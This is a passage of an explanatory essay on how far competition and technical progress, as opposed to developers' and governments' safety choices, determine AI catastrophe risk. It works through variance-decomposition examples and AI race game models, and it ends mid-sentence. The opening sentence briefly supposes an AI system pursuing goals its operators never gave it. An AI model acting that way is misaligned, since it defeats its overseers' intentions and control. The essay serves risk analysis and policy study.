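# Do external forces or developers' safety choices decide how risky AI becomes?

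## What counts as an external force and what counts as a choice

People could do serious harm by using advanced artificial intelligence to break into computer systems or build weapons, and an AI system could do so by pursuing goals that its operators never gave it. The likelihood of such harm depends on conditions that no single developer sets, such as how fast the whole industry's models improve, and on what developers and governments decide to do about safety. Even people who agree that the danger is serious disagree about how much each contributes. If competition and technical progress mostly determine the risk, one company's care does little good, and it makes more sense to work on the conditions that all companies face. If companies' own conduct mostly determines it, safety budgets, tests and release decisions deserve most of the attention. Nobody appears to have quantified the two contributions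 to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who tried would first have to decide which causes count as external forces and which as choices, and the same cause can be an external force for a company and a choice for a government.

### A delayed model

A decision from late 2026 shows both external forces and choice at work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training; whoever steals them has the model) and to improve its alignment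 (how well its behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values). No security incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

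Google, meanwhile, was releasing models quickly. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a new one on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. It was the fourth in its family in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and it had updated its top models in recent months while holding back the general release of some newer ones.

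An external force is a condition that a given decision-maker cannot control. Google's releases were an external force for Anthropic, as were customer demand, the money available from investors and the general advance of the field. An institutional choice is a safety decision made by a developer or, where stated, a government, such as how much to spend, what to test, when to release or what rules to write. Choices include safeguards, which are measures that limit a model's harmful use or behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or running a separate program to screen its inputs and outputs. Choices also include racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means holding back capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic presented its delay as pacing.

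The risk outcome is the quantity one wants to explain, and one needs to name it each time. The delay might well lower the chance that somebody steals Anthropic's weights, and it might also improve the next model's score on a safety test. But it might barely lower the probability of a catastrophe caused by any company's model, even if it does everything Anthropic hopes for within the company.

There is some doubt about how much of a choice this was. Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original starting date. But it accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its October filing for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the choice was probably real. Anthropic also expected it to bring a competitive disadvantage, warning investors in the same filing that safety measures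 "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Most of the outside pressure on a developer consists of decisions that other people made. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026). That release was Anthropic's choice, but for OpenAI it was an external force. Modellers call a factor exogenous if it comes from outside the model or actor under study, and endogenous if it arises within. A study of one company can therefore treat rivals' releases as exogenous, but a study of the whole industry has to treat them as endogenous.

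### The boundary moves with the actor

If the leading AI developer postpones a model and its rivals carry on as before, the first model of that capability arrives later by the length of the delay or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. Amodei, as Lotz quotes him, says that the American frontier companies (those with the most capable models) are "rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose the leader delays by six weeks. If its nearest rival is four weeks behind, the first such model arrives four weeks later, because the rival gets there first. If the rival is three months behind, the first such model arrives the full six weeks later. If the company that delays was in second place, the date does not change.

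If the leading companies delay together, the length of time they can hold back a capability depends on their lead over the first developer outside the agreement, which may be much longer than one company's lead over its nearest rival. If a government can bind every developer on its territory, only foreign developers remain outside the agreement. This calculation ignores how rivals might react, and it estimates when capabilities arrive rather than how much harm they cause. But it explains why capability growth looks like an external force to a single company and more like a policy choice to a state.

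*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sorts its proposals in much this way. A company can give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, and Anthropic committed itself to doing so. Limits on the rate of progress require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and they also need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A worldwide arrangement requires states to deal with one another. After an earlier round of slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by single firms.

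The table sets four factors against three actors. Its entries are judgements of degree.

| Factor | One developer | The leading developers together | A state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Mostly external; it sets only its own pace | Partly a choice, if they coordinate and no outsider is close behind | Largely a choice at home, through law; mostly external abroad |
| Competition | External, though its own releases put pressure on rivals | Partly a choice, through common standards; law restricts some agreements | Partly a choice at home, through rules that bind every firm; rivalry with other states is external |
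| Safety spending | A choice, within what revenue and investors allow | A choice; a common minimum reduces the disadvantage of spending more | An indirect choice: it can require spending or pay for research |
| Regulation | External, apart from lobbying and advice | Mostly external, with more influence and the option of voluntary codes | A choice at home; other states' rules are external |

In the middle column, what an industry "could" do means only what its members could do if they managed to agree, because an industry doesn't make decisions the way a company does. Something similar is true of the world's governments as a group. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that countries lack an overarching authority that could impose even well-designed rules on them.

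Whether a factor is external also depends on the period considered. A company can do little to change its computing capacity or trained staff in six weeks, but over five years both depend largely on its own investment decisions. Calling a factor external is therefore incomplete without specifying the actor and the period.

### Four questions that often run together

People tend to ask several different questions in the same words, and an invented example helps separate them. Five developers have equally capable models. Without safeguards, 10% of attempts at some serious misuse would succeed on each model. Four developers have safeguards that block 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the fifth has none. The success rate is 1% for four models and 10% for the fifth, or 2.8% on average if attackers spread their attempts evenly.

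The harm requires capable models, people who want to misuse them, and gaps in the safeguards, and the level of risk depends on all three. If the models could not help with the misuse at all, the risk would be zero.

What explains the differences between cases is a separate question. In these five cases, safeguards explain all of the difference, because capability is the same in each. If we had instead followed one developer over several years, with the same safeguards and ever stronger models, capability would have explained all of it. A variance share, the fraction of the spread in an outcome that goes with the spread in one factor, therefore describes only the set of cases studied. A cause that is necessary for the harm still has a share of zero if it is the same in every case.

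The effect of one developer's choice depends on which developer makes it. If the fifth developer copied the others' safeguards, the average would drop from 2.8% to 1%. If one of the careful four made its safeguards perfect, the average would drop only to 2.6%. And if attackers all look for the weakest model, the rate is 10% whatever the careful four do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a real possibility of this type, in which the research group least averse to risk decides the outcome for everybody by publishing a dangerous system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue more generally that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

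Whether a developer will make a change is a question of prediction. The fifth developer may be able to add safeguards but never do so, because they cost money or because its managers think the danger is exaggerated. Amodei's position depends on this distinction between what companies could do and what they will do if left to themselves. He holds that the right choices could make the risks very small, but he also considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards, as Business Today reported.

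Confusion comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another. Even if danger rises with capability, developers' conduct may still matter a lot. And good management at one company may not make the world safe, even if well-run companies have fewer incidents.

### Why the causes are hard to pull apart

Even with the actor and the question fixed, external forces and choices do not act separately, partly because external forces can act through choices. When competition leads to harm, it often does so by changing safety policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers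 feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

Both competition and a decision about safety caused the Uber crash, because competitive pressure influenced the engineers' decision to switch off the brake. An investigator who compares only cars with the brake switched off will therefore see little effect of competition, since the pressure had already shaped that decision. But looking only at the pressure would miss that a rule requiring a working brake could have kept it from leading to a crash. Hendrycks and colleagues list competitive races as an environmental or structural cause of AI risk and failures within organisations as an accidental one, and the Uber case would fit either category.

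A developer's choices can also change the external forces it later faces. This is feedback, and it happens when, for example, one company's safety policy changes how its rivals behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which he announced the delay, calls the hopeful version of this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, without figures. He also concedes that, although a company has more influence on others when it leads, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic's example induces rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI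 far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a policy meant to reduce risk also adds to the pressure that produces it. Neither essay measures which effect is larger.

The third complication is interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The safeguards in the earlier example stop nine in ten misuses that would otherwise succeed. On a model that would otherwise let 10% of attempts succeed, they remove nine percentage points of risk. On an older, weaker model that would let 0.1% succeed, the same safeguards remove 0.09 points, a hundredth as much. The difference comes wholly from capability, so there is no single figure for what the safeguards contribute. Capability could also change their effect in another way, if more capable models turned out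 to get round safeguards that held weaker ones.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, build interaction into their basic formula, which they borrow from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and widespread a source of danger is, exposure means how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability means how easily it damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so it isn't meant for calculating a probability. But the factors don't simply add up. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by slowing down, taking a safer road or wearing a seatbelt, and how much the seatbelt helps depends on the speed. They conclude that when investigating a failure in a complex system, it is more useful to work out what each of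 several factors contributed than to search for one root cause.

The causes of AI risk are hard to sort into separate categories. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) distinguishes risks that start from social structures, such as a race that pushes a firm to release an untested model, from risks that start from an AI system, and treats harmful feedback loops as a third class. He admits that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off further ones. A forum essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, says structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries.

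### The main positions

On one view, incentives and technology determine outcomes, so different managers under the same pressures would produce much the same results. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come close to this view for single actors, but they expect collective rules and institutions to make a difference. They are therefore not technological determinists, who believe that technology develops the same way whatever people decide.

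A second view is that the conduct of organisations decides how risky AI becomes. Amodei puts this most clearly when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, though he includes the choices of "the societies that govern it" as well as those of developers.

The third view is that the answer varies with conditions. A company's safety policy may matter a great deal when the company has a long lead and its safeguards work, but very little when a careless rival is a month behind. Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of risk fits this view best. This view is also the hardest of the three to test, because it requires evidence on how the causes combine as well as on each one alone.

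## How variance is divided among causes

To calculate a variance share, an analyst needs a set of cases in which the risk differs, such as developers, years or runs of a computer model. Variance measures how spread out the risk is across these cases, as the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians have standard ways of dividing it among causes. Examples small enough to work out by hand show that the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes beforehand.

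### First-order and total-effect indices

Call the risk outcome Y and one of its causes X. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

E[Y|X] is the average outcome among cases with the same value of X. The first term on the right measures how much those averages vary across values of X. The second term is the average spread among cases with the same X. If X is the number of close rivals a developer has, the first term measures how much average risk varies between developers with one rival, two rivals and so on. The second measures how much risk varies among developers with the same number of rivals.

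Dividing the first term by the whole variance gives the first-order index, or Sobol' index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

First-order index of X = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

This is the fraction of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning X exactly. For the total-effect index, the analyst instead knows every cause except X. If ~X stands for all those other causes, then

Total-effect index of X = E[Var(Y|~X)] / Var(Y)

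The total effect of X is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other cause were known. When the causes are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others, the total effect combines the effect of X alone, which the first-order index measures, with the effect of its interactions with other causes. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that a total effect larger than the first-order index therefore shows that X interacts with other causes. Researchers can use the first-order index to help decide which unknown to investigate first, and the total effect to help decide which unknowns to ignore, because a cause with a total effect of zero could take any value without changing the outcome.

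### When risk is a product

Example A has two causes. Capability pressure, C, is an external force, and safeguard strength, S, is a choice. Both range from 0 to 1, all values are equally likely, and the two are independent. The risk is

R = C(1 − S)

Risk has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 7/144. For a given C, the average of 1 − S is 1/2, so the average risk is C/2, which has a variance of 3/144. Capability pressure therefore has a first-order index of 3/7, or 43%. Safeguards have the same index because C and 1 − S are interchangeable in the formula. The remaining 1/7, or 14%, comes from the interaction. Adding this to each factor's first-order index gives a total effect of 4/7, or 57%. The two total effects add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

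The 14% is the interaction described earlier, in which safeguards remove more risk from a more capable model. Safeguards account for 43% of the variance without this interaction, 57% with all of it and 50% with half of it.

Many analysts miss interactions because they vary one input at a time and hold the rest fixed. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing investments under uncertainty and found that most used this method. They point out that it fails even for a formula as simple as price times quantity, which has the same form as example A. Suppose C = 0.1 and S = 0.5. Moving safeguards through their whole range changes the risk by 0.1, and doing the same with capability changes it by 0.5, so capability looks five times as influential. If C starts at 0.9 instead, the changes are 0.9 for safeguards and 0.5 for capability,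 so safeguards look more influential.

### Estimating the indices with repeated runs

Few realistic models are simple enough to solve for both indices with algebra, so researchers usually estimate them by running the model many times. They draw two independent lists of cases, A and B, from the ranges they assumed. Then, for each factor, they copy A and replace that factor's values with those from B.

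Suppose the first case in list A has C = 0.8 and S = 0.3, which gives a risk of 0.56, and the first case in list B has C = 0.4 and S = 0.9, which gives 0.04. Replacing only the A case's capability with the B case's produces a mixed case with C = 0.4 and S = 0.3, which gives 0.28. The mixed case shares only capability with the B case, so if the outputs of such pairs tend to rise and fall together over thousands of cases, capability must be the reason. The covariance of those outputs estimates the numerator of capability's first-order index. The mixed case differs from the A case only in capability, so half the average squared difference between the outputs of these pairs estimates the numerator of capability's total effect.

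The procedure takes M(D + 2) runs, where M is the number of cases in each list and D is the number of factors, according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). A list can need a few thousand cases, according to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025). With 1,000 cases in each list, two factors would take 4,000 runs and ten would take 12,000. If each run is slow, researchers can first build an emulator, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Francom and Nachtsheim tried this on a model of how metals deform, which has ten uncertain inputs. An emulator built from 1,000 runs gave nearly the same indices as a direct calculation with two million runs.

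Nobody can rerun the AI industry with one factor changed, so we need a method that works on real-world data. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini, 2026) studies one that needs only a single ordinary sample. It sorts the cases by a factor X and compares each case's outcome with its neighbour's. If X matters a lot, neighbours will have similar outcomes. This gives a first-order index for X, but a strong association between X and the outcome could still have some other cause.

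### The range of possible policies

More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct a badly chosen range. Example B shows how much the range matters. It uses the logarithm of risk, so that factors which multiply the risk become terms that one can add and subtract:

log risk = c − s

Let c stand for external conditions and s for safety effort. They are independent, with c uniform between 0 and 4 and s uniform between 0 and 2. The variance of a uniform quantity is its width squared, divided by 12, so c contributes 1.333 and s contributes 0.333. External conditions therefore account for 80% of the variance and safety effort for 20%. The two do not interact on this scale.

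Now suppose someone argues that far stricter policies are possible, so the analyst lets safety effort range from 0 to 4. Both factors then contribute 1.333 to the variance, or 50% each. Raising s by one unit still cuts the risk by 63%, whatever the conditions, so the shares changed only because the analyst counts more policies as possible.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, argue that the indices are useful only if they are robust to uncertainty in the assumed input distributions. For AI, this uncertainty is large and partly political. An analyst who looks at what companies have done voluntarily will use a narrow range for safety effort, while one who includes a legally enforced halt to training will use a wide one. Because a state has more options than a single developer, the share of variance attributed to institutional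 choices can be larger in an analysis written for a government than in one written for a company, even if both analysts agree on every fact about the technology.

The shares also depend on the scale used to measure risk. If we keep the original ranges of example B but divide the variance of the risk itself instead of its logarithm, external conditions account for 62%, safety effort for 18% and their interaction for 20%. On this scale, the highest risks dominate the variance, and they occur only when conditions are bad and safety effort is low.

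The shares also depend on whether the outcome is a probability or an event. Suppose R in example A is the probability of an accident, and the analyst wants to explain whether an accident happens. The average probability is 1/4, so the variance of the event is 3/16, or 27/144. Capability, safeguards and their interaction together account for 7/144, which is 26% of that variance. The other 74% is chance. Low shares for both factors would then mean only that individual accidents are hard to predict. Either factor could still greatly raise or lower the probability of an accident.

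### When pressure weakens safety policy

Examples A and B assume that developers choose their safeguards without regard to the pressure on them. The Uber crash described earlier is a case where that assumption fails, since competitive pressure helped to persuade engineers to switch off the brake. Example C keeps the formula log risk = c − s but makes safety effort fall as pressure rises:

s = constant − 0.5c + e

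The term e is the part of safety effort that has nothing to do with pressure, such as the convictions of a particular management. It is independent of c. The variance of c is 1.333, as before, and the variance of e is 0.333. Substituting s into the formula for risk gives

log risk = 1.5c − e − constant

Pressure accounts for 90% of the total variance (1.5² × 1.333 = 3.0, out of 3.333). Independent differences in policy account for the other 10%.

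By the first-order index, competitive pressure accounts for 90% of the variance, but much of that share acts through developers' safety policy. If developers did not cut safety effort under pressure, c would contribute 1.333 instead of 3.0. A rule that stopped them from doing so, and left their other differences unchanged, would halve the total variance, from 3.333 to 1.667.

Dividing the variance is harder if the analyst can observe pressure and safety effort but not e. The two inputs are then correlated (−0.71 with these numbers), and their shares of the variance overlap. If both are normally distributed, the indices are as follows.

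| Index | Pressure | Safety effort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 90% | 80% | 170% |
| Total-effect | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Shapley | 55% | 45% | 100% |

Safety effort has a first-order index of 80% partly because low effort is a sign of high pressure, so learning how much effort a developer makes also reveals a lot about its circumstances. The total effects are small for the same reason, since an analyst who already knows one input learns less from the other. With independent inputs, a total effect can never be smaller than the first-order index for the same input, but here both total effects are. The usual estimation procedure also fails, because swapping one factor's values between lists creates combinations that would rarely or never occur.

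Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe attempts to extend the ordinary decomposition to inputs that depend on each other. Some of these give a factor negative importance, and they require every combination of inputs to be possible to some degree. That requirement could easily fail for AI. If no developer under intense pressure has ever kept strong safeguards, no cases show what strong safeguards would do under that pressure.

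Owen and Prieur recommend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to variance, the method adds factors one at a time, measures how much more variance each explains, and averages the results over every possible order. In example C, pressure explains 90% of the variance if added first and a further 20% if added second, for an average of 55%. The corresponding figures for safety effort are 80% and 10%, for an average of 45%. The resulting shares, known as Shapley effects, are never negative and add up to 100%. In example A, where the inputs are independent, the method splits the interaction evenly and gives each factor 50%.

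Shapley effects do not show which inputs cause the outcome. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes a model in which the outcome depends on only one of two correlated inputs. The other input still gets a share of the variance equal to half the squared correlation. If AI risk depended only on competitive pressure, and companies' publicity about safety had a correlation of 0.8 with that pressure, publicity would get 32% of the variance despite having no effect on risk.

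The 55% and 45% in example C come from a rule for sharing credit fairly. If we know that pressure drives safety effort and not the reverse, the 90% better describes where the differences came from. To predict what a regulation would achieve, we need the equation for safety effort, which none of the indices provides.

### Why a share does not measure importance

A division of variance can fail to show the effect of a widely used safeguard. If every developer in example A had safeguards of strength 0.9, the risk would be 0.1 × C, so capability would explain all of the variance and safeguards none. Yet safeguards would have reduced the average risk by 90%, from 0.5 to 0.05.

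If one developer in ten then drops all its safeguards, regardless of its capability, the average risk rises to 0.095. The first-order index is now 67% for safeguards and 11% for capability, and the interaction between them accounts for the other 22%. The safeguards protect each developer that uses them as well as before, but their share rose from zero to two thirds because some developers stopped using them. A successful safety standard can therefore reduce the share of variance attributed to safety policy, because it removes the differences between developers that the method relies on.

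A cause that nobody can change may also account for a large share of the variance. Someone choosing between policies needs to know how much each would lower the expected risk and what it would cost. The share of variance shows neither of these, nor whether the total risk is high or low.

### Company profits and climate projections

Economists have had a similar argument for decades about whether some businesses earn much more than others because of their industry or because of something about the business itself. In *Do Markets Differ Much?*, Richard Schmalensee (1985) used American manufacturing data for a single year, 1975, and found that industry accounted for about 20% of the variance in the rate of return, while a business's market share accounted for less than 1%. He found no sign that the parent firm mattered. About 80% of the variance remained unexplained.

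Richard Rumelt's *How Much Does Industry Matter?* (1991) used four years of data from the same government programme, which made it possible to separate lasting differences between businesses from yearly changes. A single year of data cannot do this. In one of his two samples, lasting differences between business units accounted for 46% of the variance and lasting differences between industries for only 8%. Another 8% came from industry conditions that changed from year to year, and about 1% came from the parent corporation. Much of the variance that Schmalensee had been unable to explain came from differences between individual businesses.

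In *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, Anita McGahan and Michael Porter (1997) analyzed data from 1981 to 1994, including sectors outside manufacturing. They attributed 19% of the variance in profitability to industry, 32% to the individual business, 4% to the corporate parent and 2% to the year. Industry mattered less in manufacturing than in sectors such as services and retail. So the estimate for industry depended on the period, the sectors and how many years of data the researchers had.

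These studies separate the effect of industry from the effect of the individual business, but the business effect includes external forces as well as choices. A business may differ from its competitors because it inherited a patent or a good location, and the method counts such luck together with good management. An AI study that compared developers would have the same problem. A developer with few incidents might have good safety policies, or its customers might rarely try anything dangerous.

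Climate scientists divide uncertainty about the future instead of differences between existing cases. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, compared temperature projections from 15 climate models under three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. They divided the uncertainty among natural fluctuations, disagreement between models and differences between scenarios. For the next decade or two, the choice of scenario made little difference, and most of the uncertainty came from the models and natural fluctuations. By the end of the century, the scenario was the largest source of uncertainty about global temperature.

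The emissions scenario depends partly on human choice. Emissions accumulate and the climate responds slowly, so the share of variance due to choice grew with the time horizon. The share due to AI safety decisions could also grow if their effects build up, for instance through research that takes years to produce useful results. It could shrink if early decisions settle the outcome. The climate study's result depends on the three scenarios that Hawkins and Sutton included, which is the same weakness as in example B. But climate scientists at least had models that turn emissions into temperatures, and they could check those models against past weather.

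### Calculations for AI

No published study appears to have divided the variance of catastrophic AI risk in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, helps explain why. It reports that most work on such risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. Experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them.

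In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided a narrower quantity, the increase in expected damage from cyberattacks due to AI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. All four contributed to the increase, and no single factor was the main contributor across the scenarios. The estimates came from cybersecurity experts and from language models acting as simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The four factors don't separate external forces from developers' choices, because either a developer's safeguards or slower capability growth could reduce the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the chance of success.

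The calculation with the closest method is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing hardware and human researchers. In the model, this happens only if both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing) improve fast enough. Tadepalli drew values for six uncertain inputs 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49% of the draws, but warns against treating that figure as a probability.

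The growth rate of efficiency had a first-order index of 45%, the growth of research staff had 11%, and the other four inputs had 2% or less each. Learning the values of all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance. Because the inputs are independent, the total effect of efficiency growth must be the remaining 76%. The difference between 76% and 45%, nearly a third of the variance, comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs.

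As in example B, the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model tests whether efficiency improves fast enough by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which is a subtraction on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02, a factor of nearly five, because published estimates disagree widely. The range for staff growth is 0.64 to 1.15, a factor of less than two. Efficiency growth therefore gets a larger share of the variance mainly because researchers know less about it. Better measurements could shrink that share even if the technology stayed the same.

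In this model, an intelligence explosion cannot occur without capability growth. Yet the index for growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, one of the inputs that determine capability growth, rounds to zero. Capability improves fast enough in 85% of the draws, so knowing that input more precisely would seldom change the result. None of the six inputs is a decision about safety, and an intelligence explosion is not itself a catastrophe. Estimating the share of variance due to institutional choices would require adding to Tadepalli's calculation a model of how developers respond to rapid progress and how much their responses reduce the harm.

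## When game theory says competition fixes the outcome

Game theory can model how developers respond to their circumstances and to one another. In a typical model of an AI race, each developer does whatever serves it best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no developer would gain by changing its strategy alone. If a race has only one equilibrium, the conditions of the race determine the outcome, and replacing a company's managers changes nothing unless the new ones want different things. If it has several, the outcome also depends on what the developers expect each other to do.

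### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. More safety means slower progress. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains that only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. The teams may prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster. In the model, enmity is the lack of this preference.

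A small example shows how competition lowers safety. Suppose that a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Each team cares only about winning safely. Team A has a skill of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, and both know this. B can drop its safety to zero, which gives it a score of 0.5. A can then set its safety no higher than 0.3 without losing, so the chance of disaster is 70%. A would prefer to be more careful, but it would then lose to B, which takes no care at all. If B valued A's safe victory half as much as its own, A could raise its safety to 0.6 before B had any reason to overtake it.

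With full enmity, then, the winner can be only as safe as its lead in skill allows. If skills fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. The average chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5, so that it matters less relative to the speed gained by cutting safety, the chance is 83% even with two teams. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' general finding that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

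They also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. If the two teams in the example knew neither their own skill nor their rival's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. A team that doesn't know its position gives up only a small chance of winning for each bit of extra care, but two teams that know they are evenly matched will keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until neither has any left.

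Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes "doom", but it delays AGI. They assume that firms see enormous value in being first and that doom would harm every firm, whichever one caused it.

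If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. A firm with many rivals that spends more on safety may lose the prize altogether, rather than just get it later as a firm without rivals would. Splitting up the industry therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and doom more likely once it does.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda explains that firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them anyway. In an invented example, AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Building AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the winner, but a firm that loses the race gets −20 because it faces the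 same chance of catastrophe without the prize. Since a firm cannot stop the others, it prefers to race, even though every firm would be better off if none of them built AGI.

If one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course, this calculation changes for the others. According to the Harris School's account, rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. An announcement alone would not be enough, because the firm would still gain by racing after making it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may also support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

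The effect of a policy also depends on an external condition, the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but below the critical number of firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. A government that restricts computing power might therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

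Polborn (2025), one of the three authors, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, every player enters a product, and the least restrained product determines the chance of catastrophe. All players then choose the same level of restraint, and the preferences of the most reckless one determine which levels are possible. If the prize is small compared with the loss in a catastrophe, two rivals are the worst case, because with more players a slight loosening of restraint is less likely to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that the race stops when one team succeeds and that only that team's safety counts. Whether a merger between developers would reduce the risk depends on which set of assumptions is closer to the truth, and the models don't show which.

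*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes firms that race at a loss, in conditions it calls the "suicide region". In that model, greater potential damage enlarges the region instead of deterring the race. This result depends on the assumption that holding back does not change a firm's probability of total loss. If holding back can reduce the danger, greater potential damage may lead a firm to slow down.

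### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September, after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. They ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, firms can lower the danger, change speed at any time and respond to each other.

Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing something like the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

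There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at a hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

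Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

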